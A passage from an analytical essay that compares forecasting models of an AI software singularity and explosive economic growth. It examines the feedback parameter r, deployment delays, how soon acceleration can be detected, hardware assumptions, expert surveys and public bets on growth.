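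The deterministic version, in which progress is smooth, reaches a singularity after 16.65 months. Chan and colleagues give a similar figure, 17 months, but for the time until progress becomes ten times as fast. They also treat 4.5 months as the full length of the first doubling, while Li and colleagues treat it as the initial doubling time, which shortens before the first doubling is complete. Under Chan and colleagues' interpretation, the singularity would come after 19 months.

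Randomness does not change the threshold, which stays at r = 1. An explosion is certain if r is above 1, because the average wait between improvements shrinks fast enough for infinitely many improvements to fit into a finite time. At or below 1, the average wait never gets shorter, so an explosion is impossible. This holds whether improvements are all the same size or vary in size at random.

The date, however, depends heavily on the size of the improvements:

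| Size of each improvement | Average time to singularity (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

If progress comes in many small steps, short and long waits largely cancel out, but if it comes in a few large ones, a single slow step can delay the explosion. Nobody has measured the typical size of an improvement in AI software, so the width of the range of arrival dates is uncertain too.

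The certainty of an explosion above the threshold also depends on the assumption that technology is never lost. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) analyses a different model, in which people combine existing goods to make new ones. Without losses, the number of goods grows very slowly, then rapidly, and always reaches infinity in finite time. If goods can also disappear, chance determines whether the process explodes or dies out. Losing an established software technique seems much less likely than losing a craft in a small ancient society, so losses matter more for the early history that Roodman models than for AI.

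As the singularity approaches, the uncertainty about the remaining time stays the same in proportion to its length. If each improvement is a doubling, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 90% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. To be 95% sure of completing a 12-month response before the singularity, a government would have to start while software was still expected to take at least 5.6 months to double. The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months, when it is already too late to be that sure.

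### An infinite average wait

These ranges assume that r is known. Li and colleagues also consider an uncertain r, with a 90% chance of lying between 0.73 and 2.09, an interval that Chan and colleagues cite. This gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median time to a singularity in the smooth version is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Including the cases where r is not above 1, the overall chance of a singularity is 37% within 17 months and 63% within five years.

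Even among only the cases where an explosion is certain, the average wait is infinite, because some of them have an r barely above 1 and extremely long waits. For long waits, doubling the length roughly halves the chance of waiting longer than that. Waits of 10 to 20 years are therefore about twice as likely as waits of 20 to 40 years, but only half as long, so each group adds about six months to the average. Waits of 40 to 80 years add another six months, as does each further doubling, so the total grows without limit.

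The same thing happens with any distribution whose density is continuous and positive around the threshold. It does not happen when r is known and only the arrival of improvements is random, because very long waits are then much rarer.

The infinite average has little practical meaning, because it depends on r staying constant for centuries. But it is a good reason not to summarise a forecast by its average date. The median date and the chance of an explosion within a stated period are more informative.

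### Deployment delays

An improvement speeds up research only after developers have put it to use. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to their smooth model, so that today's research workforce depends on the software of, say, three months ago. Any fixed delay, however short, prevents a singularity at every value of r. During each three-month period, research can draw only on software that existed before the period began, so progress in that period is finite, and so is total progress by any date. They prove that a fixed delay also prevents a singularity in a version with random improvements.

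A delay rules out hyperbolic growth in the strict sense but need not prevent explosive growth. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. Software that has improved a thousandfold would have improved a millionfold in total about six months later, and a trillionfold six months after that. Roodman similarly notes that delays rule out infinite output but not enormous output. The proof assumes that the delay applies to the whole feedback loop, so it doesn't cover a system in which some improvements speed up research immediately.

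If developers divert a constant half of the AI workforce from research to other work, such as safety, and there is no delay, the singularity in the illustration comes after about 44 months instead of 17. To prevent it, they would have to keep raising the diverted share as the technology improves, to 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

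### Detecting acceleration

Li and colleagues also ask how soon an observer could distinguish an explosion from steady exponential growth. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the observer sees every improvement as it arrives, knows the initial pace, and knows exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if an explosion were under way. The table shows when this observer could decide between the two with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

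| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average time until decision (months) | Average time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

When improvements are small, the evidence builds up while most of the time before an explosion remains, but when they are doubling-sized, the observer can decide only after progress has become about 11 times as fast. The evidence is also weaker when r is close to 1. If each improvement has an eighth of the effect on the pace, the observer needs to see about four times as many improvements, although an explosion would also take longer to arrive.

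Real observers know much less. Li and colleagues estimate, without a full proof, that an observer who doesn't know the initial pace needs about 1.6 times as many improvements. If the observer also doesn't know how strong the acceleration is, no fixed number of improvements is enough to detect every possible explosion, because a weak enough one looks like steady growth.

It is also hard to tell what counts as an improvement. Outsiders see papers and new models, and some apparent advances turn out to be mistakes. OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematical manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error. Even a correct result may contribute nothing to the next generation of AI systems, so a rising count of discoveries is weak evidence that the feedback loop is accelerating.

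## Which inputs and modelling choices move the probability

The models' results differ so widely partly because they describe different events under different assumptions.

| Model | Event | Taken for granted | Inputs sampled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 takeoff model | AI can do every cognitive task before 2100 | Investment speeds up once AI proves useful | Training requirement, returns to research, σ and others | 89% |
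| Davidson and Houlden | At least three years of AI progress in one year | AI does all AI research; hardware stays fixed | Initial speed-up, r, parallel-labour exponent, ceiling | 57% |
| AI Futures Model, Lifland's inputs | Better research taste alone makes progress accelerate | AI has taken over coding | Three inputs on taste and idea difficulty | 38% |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Self-sustaining acceleration | Fixed hardware and staff; no shortage of computing for experiments | Six, including efficiency progress and σ | 49% |
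| Li and colleagues | A software singularity at any date | AI does all AI research; r stays constant; no delays | r | 74% |
| Roodman's model | World output becomes infinite | The process since 10,000 BCE continues | Random shocks | Almost 100%; median date 2047 |
| Davidson and colleagues' 2026 formula | Hyperbolic growth | σ is 1; the user chooses the automation share | None | Needs 13% automation |
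| GATE, as run by Potlogea and Ho | Growth of world output | A planner with foresight; no robots or building delays | None | 23% in 2027 |
| Jones and Tonetti's model | Infinite income | Past automation continues, or machines improve as in the computer industry | None | Not this century, or before 2060 |
| Korinek and colleagues | US growth in the year to 2030 | A scenario for what AI can do and how widely people use it | None in the three scenarios | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |

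Only Roodman's percentage is a share of runs in which world output grows by 30% a year. Davidson's 89% is about what AI could do, and the other four are about the pace of AI research.

### Comparable results

Four of the studies address nearly the same question, which is whether each improvement makes the next one come faster when AI supplies the research effort and hardware stays fixed.

| Study | Middle value of r | Range | Share above the threshold |
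|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (all draws) | 58% |
| Tadepalli, efficiency condition only | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 (95%) | 56% |
| AI Futures Model, taste only | about 0.8 | – | 38% |
| Li and colleagues | about 1.24 | 0.73 to 2.09 (90%) | 74% |

Li and colleagues use almost the same middle value for r as Davidson and Houlden, but their share is 16 percentage points higher. With a middle value of 1.24 and Davidson and Houlden's wider range, the share would be 60%. Most of the gap therefore comes from Li and colleagues' narrower range for r, and very little from the difference in middle values.

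### From a conditional share to a probability

To turn a conditional share into a probability of explosive growth, a reader has to supply the steps the model leaves out. Suppose a reader gives AI a 70% chance of doing all AI research by 2040 and accepts the 57% share from Davidson and Houlden.

| Situation | Probability | Chance of explosive growth in that situation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
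| AI does all AI research, and software alone yields three years of progress in one | 40% | 40% | 16% |
| AI does all AI research, but software progress is slower | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| AI does not do all AI research by 2040 | 30% | 2% | 0.6% |
| **Total** | 100% | | **23%** |

Lowering the simulated share from 57% to 30% reduces the total probability only to 19%, while halving the chance of full automation reduces it to 12%. This total depends less on the simulated share than on judgements the simulation doesn't cover about whether AI will take over the research and how that would affect the rest of the economy.

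Experts' forecasts of when full automation will arrive can shift by decades from one survey to the next. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a large expert survey with a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the technology. A survey one year earlier had put full automation in 2164. If the 2116 median is right, full automation this century has less than even odds, and so does any forecast that depends on it.

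Published probabilities also differ in whether they already include this step. Erdil and Besiroglu's "about even" odds are for widespread automation and explosive growth both happening. They report that Davidson's 2021 review gave a 30% chance of explosive growth this century, conditional on sufficiently advanced AI. If such AI has an 80% chance of arriving, and explosive growth is very unlikely without it, Davidson's figure implies an unconditional chance of about 24%, roughly half of theirs.

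### The middle and width of the range for r

Davidson and Houlden use a log-uniform distribution that runs from a third of the median to three times it. For a median m and a range that extends by a factor k in each direction, the share of draws with r above 1 is

1/2 + ln(m) / (2 × ln(k))

as long as 1 lies inside the range. The table applies this to four possible medians.

| Median r | Basis | Twofold range | Threefold range | Tenfold range |
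|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Davidson and Houlden without their capability adjustment | 13% | 27% | 39% |
| 0.83 | Computer chess | 37% | 42% | 46% |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden | 63% | 58% | 54% |
| 1.89 | Language models, from publications | 96% | 79% | 64% |

With the threefold range, changing only the median moves the share from 27% to 79%, and each of these medians has some published basis. The lowest follows Davidson and Houlden's derivation but omits the doubling of r for gains in capability, keeping every other adjustment in the same proportion.

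The separate estimate for efficiency alone is between 1 and 2, but it omits the main derivation's reductions for fixed hardware and for easy improvements being used up. Applying those reductions would lower it to between 0.3 and 0.6, so the case for acceleration relies heavily on gains in capability.

As the range widens, the share approaches 50% whatever the median. With a tenfold range, quite different medians all give shares between 39% and 64%. A result near one half may therefore reflect a lack of evidence about r and a distribution that happens to be centred near the threshold. With a median of 1.2, a modeller would need to know r to within about 25% to get a share of 90%, and even the chess estimate has a standard error of 18%.

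### The shape and independence of the distributions

The shape of the distribution matters less than its median. If r has a log-normal distribution with a 90% chance of lying between 0.4 and 3.6, the chance that it exceeds 1 is 61%, close to the original 58%. A uniform distribution over the same range gives 81%, mainly because its median is higher, at 2.

The tails matter more for extreme outcomes. In Davidson and Houlden's study, r never exceeds 3.6 and the initial speed-up never exceeds 32, which limits how often ten years of progress can fit into one. They acknowledge that by assuming smooth trends, they probably understate the chance of extreme results in both directions, because a new paradigm could speed up progress or the current one could stall soon after full automation.

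The original study draws r and p, the parallel-labour exponent, independently. Since r is p/β, where β is the idea difficulty, drawing p and β might seem more natural. If β had its own threefold range, r would run from 0.2 to 7.2, but the share of draws with r above 1 would still be 58%. About 8% of draws would have an r above 3.6, compared with none in the original study, so very fast explosions would become more common.

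A link between r and the initial speed-up could have a similar effect. Both depend on the weight of labour in research, which Davidson and Houlden set at one half. With their other median values unchanged, their equation gives:

| Weight of labour | Initial speed-up | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.9 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.2 |
| 0.75 | 59 | 1.8 |

If computing for experiments is a serious bottleneck, progress starts more slowly and then loses speed, whereas without that bottleneck it starts fast and accelerates. Drawing the initial speed and the later change in speed independently mixes these cases, so it probably produces too many moderate explosions and too few very large or very small ones.

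### A ceiling on technology

A ceiling makes a literal singularity impossible, so adding one to Li and colleagues' model would reduce their 74% to zero. A ceiling mostly limits the size of an explosion and has less effect on whether progress accelerates at first. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, progress accelerates until software has covered a fraction 1 − 1/r of the distance to the ceiling, using the starting value of r. If the ceiling is 11 years of progress away, acceleration continues for 1.8 years' worth of progress when r starts at 1.2, and for 6.4 years' worth when it starts at 2.4.

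Software's distance from its limits also affects the odds indirectly, through r. Davidson and Houlden lower r from 1.7 to 1.2 partly because they assume this distance is about ten orders of magnitude. The same reasoning gives an r of 0.85 and a 43% chance of acceleration if the distance is six orders of magnitude, and an r of 1.38 and a 65% chance if it is 16. Their Monte Carlo study draws r and the distance separately, so it leaves out this link.

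### Fixed or growing hardware

Hardware enters these forecasts in two places, with different effects. One is the estimate of r from past data, where the modeller has to judge how much of the progress came from growing hardware. That judgement can change the odds a great deal. Ho and Whitfill's correction lowers the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, which with a threefold range reduces the share of r values above 1 from 79% to 29%.

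In a simulation, hardware that grows at a steady rate doesn't change the threshold, but it prevents progress from fading when r is below 1. If developers use the extra chips for both experiments and AI researchers, Davidson and Houlden's equation implies that software eventually doubles λ/(β − p) times for each doubling of hardware. The world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. If hardware doubles at that rate in the simulation, and λ and p take their median values from Davidson and Houlden, software would eventually double about 5 times a year at r = 0.6 and about 17 times a year at r = 0.83, compared with 4 times a year recently, ignoring the ceiling.

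At an r of 0.83, a study that holds hardware fixed would find no acceleration, even though progress could be four times as fast as today for as long as hardware keeps growing. Assuming fixed hardware is useful for asking whether software alone could sustain an explosion, but it is a poor basis for forecasting how fast AI will improve.

### Feedback from output

If higher output pays for more chips and machines, the odds of hyperbolic growth change more than with any other choice, because this feedback lowers the threshold itself. Take an r of 0.32, Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, with a threefold range from 0.11 to 0.96:

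| Feedback in the model | Threshold for r | Share of draws above it |
|---|---|---|
| Technology only | 1 | 0% |
| Machines do the research, and output pays for more of them | 0.67 | 17% |
| Machines also do nearly all production | 0.05 | 100% |

The evidence about research is the same in every row. Explosive growth goes from impossible to certain because the rows differ in how much work machines are assumed to be able to take over.

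Without any technical progress, explosive growth depends on the cost of an AI worker. In Erdil and Besiroglu's formula, the saving rate needed for explosive growth rises from 20% at $15,000 per worker to 46% at $50,000 and 75% at $100,000. Their $15,000 covers only computing, so it is too low for jobs that need a robot. They also find that spreading investment over a few years lowers growth only slightly. This suggests that the cost of replacing workers is a bigger uncertainty here than construction delays of that length.

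A lower threshold changes the odds but says little about the date.

### Tasks that always need people

If σ is below 1 and a fixed share of tasks always needs people, output can't become infinite, but it can still grow explosively for years. The table shows how far output could rise if machines could do unlimited amounts of every other task, people moved to the remaining tasks and other capital kept up. It counts only work that people do today.

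| Share of tasks that always needs people | Largest rise, σ = 0.3 | Years of 30% growth this allows | Largest rise, σ = 0.5 | Years of 30% growth this allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4 | 4-fold | 5 |
| 10% | 27-fold | 13 | 100-fold | 18 |
| 1% | 720-fold | 25 | 10,000-fold | 35 |

Tasks that always require humans therefore rule out a singularity, but they mainly limit how long explosive growth could last. The chance of explosive growth depends on whether machines take over the other tasks within a few years or over several decades. At a σ of 0.5, a hundredfold rise spread over a century is growth of less than 5% a year.

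*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute to these bottlenecks, or "weak links". The table suggests that speed is at least as important, because people who agree on σ and on which tasks will stay human could still disagree about whether growth will ever reach 30%.

### Averaging across models

A reader who doesn't know which model is right can give each a weight and average their probabilities, leaving some weight for the possibility that every model is wrong. The average only makes sense if all the probabilities refer to the same event, so averaging the whole opening table, where the events differ, would be meaningless.

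The four comparable shares average about 57%, but they are not independent. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate for computer vision, Li and colleagues' interval comes from similar publication counts, and Tadepalli pools measurements that include the training of image classifiers. The models also use the same basic equation for research. If that equation fails when research effort grows a thousandfold, all four shares could be wrong in the same direction.

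Models that return near certainty can also dominate an average. Giving Roodman's curve a weight of 10% adds almost ten percentage points.

AI Frontiers argues that governments should not "average the extremes" and should instead monitor which economic mechanisms are operating. This is good advice about growth rates, because if the world will grow at either 3% or 30%, a budget based on the 16.5% average suits neither outcome. It is not a good argument against averaging probabilities, which keeps both outcomes in view. The indicators AI Frontiers proposes, such as patents per research dollar and how deeply regulated industries adopt AI, could help readers decide how much weight to give each model. Rising research productivity, for example, would favour models with strong feedback through research.

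Choosing one model would not end the disagreement either. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* makes this point using the rival forecasts by Acemoglu and by Aghion and Bunel.

### Why modellers depart from their own results

Many of the modellers, including Davidson, Lifland, and Potlogea and Ho, do not adopt their simulations' output as their own forecast.

Erdil and Besiroglu make perhaps the largest adjustment to the models' results. They find that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks, but they put the overall odds at about even. They examined nine counterarguments, including regulation, scarce inputs such as land and energy, and people's preference for human-made goods, and found none decisive. Their estimate is lower than the models imply because the objections carry weight in combination,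 automation may not get that far, and the models may be unreliable so far outside their usual conditions.

These adjustments are reasonable, since modellers know what they left out, but readers can't check them as easily as they can check a simulation. Davidson and Houlden say they don't put much faith in their specific numbers and ask readers to take at most one significant figure seriously. At that precision, their 57% and Tadepalli's 49% are barely different.

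### Economists' and AI researchers' forecasts

Forecasts by people who weren't running these models offer a partial check. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The median forecast for US growth was 2.5% a year in every group. Karger and colleagues compare this with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

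The economists gave a 14% chance to a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI outperforms every software engineer and runs companies as well as a competent chief executive, while robots do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Under that scenario, they forecast 3.5% growth in 2050, with an 80% interval from 1% to 7%. If the remaining 20% is split evenly above and below that interval, they gave growth above 7% only about a 10% chance. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% by 2030 with AI that does only cognitive work.

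This directly conflicts with the models, because the economists surveyed took AI's abilities as given and judged only their economic effect. Their reasons included the decades that earlier technologies took to raise productivity, an ageing population, the years it takes to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of any precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed economy. Many of the models omit delays and slow construction. However, the lack of precedent is weaker evidence about machines that can do nearly every industrial task, because no economy has had them.

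The survey also closed nine months before METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in pace. Respondents to a new survey might give the rapid scenario a higher probability, but that alone would do little to raise the economists' growth forecasts.

Discussion has not brought superforecasters and AI experts closer to agreement on explosive growth. Asterisk's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) describes a 2022 tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 AI experts for the chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100. The median was 5% among superforecasters and 25% among AI experts. Participants read each other's arguments and could win rewards for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5%, while the AI experts'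 was still 25%. In a follow-up, 22 people with opposing views each spent 20 to 80 hours over two months learning to summarise the other side's case to that side's satisfaction, but their forecasts did not converge either.

The essay's author, a sceptic of explosive growth, concludes that the arguments on both sides are weak evidence, so people stay close to the beliefs they started with. To close the gap from 2.5% to 25%, Bayes' rule requires evidence that is 13 times as likely if explosive growth is coming as if it isn't. A simulation whose result depends on the range its author chose for r can't provide evidence that strong.

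Neither group is neutral. Economists know the growth models and their bottlenecks, so their forecasts are not fully independent of the models. Moll and Imas suggest that people in the AI industry may extrapolate from their own surroundings to the whole economy, and they also mention motivated reasoning. They note that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year.

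### Bets on growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, the wager Moll joined, measures the 15% rise in US output per person from the previous peak, so a rebound from recession doesn't count. Only humans count towards the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems.

Only five people took part in the bet, and one of them, Andrew Ho, put up $200,000 of the $240,000 on the sceptical side, so its break-even probability of 20% is not a market estimate. The 20% figure is also correct only if a dollar is worth the same whoever wins. If a dollar were worth half as much to both sides after such a boom, because everyone would be richer, the break-even probability would be 33%. Optimists would then need to think the boom more than 33% likely for the bet to be worth taking, while sceptics could take it at any probability below that. The bet doesn't cover growth after 2033.

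*Explosive Growth Bet* describes an earlier wager between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders, with a later deadline and a higher bar. Barnett wins if world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak by 2043, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth. He also wins if world energy consumption rises by that much, even without explosive growth in output.
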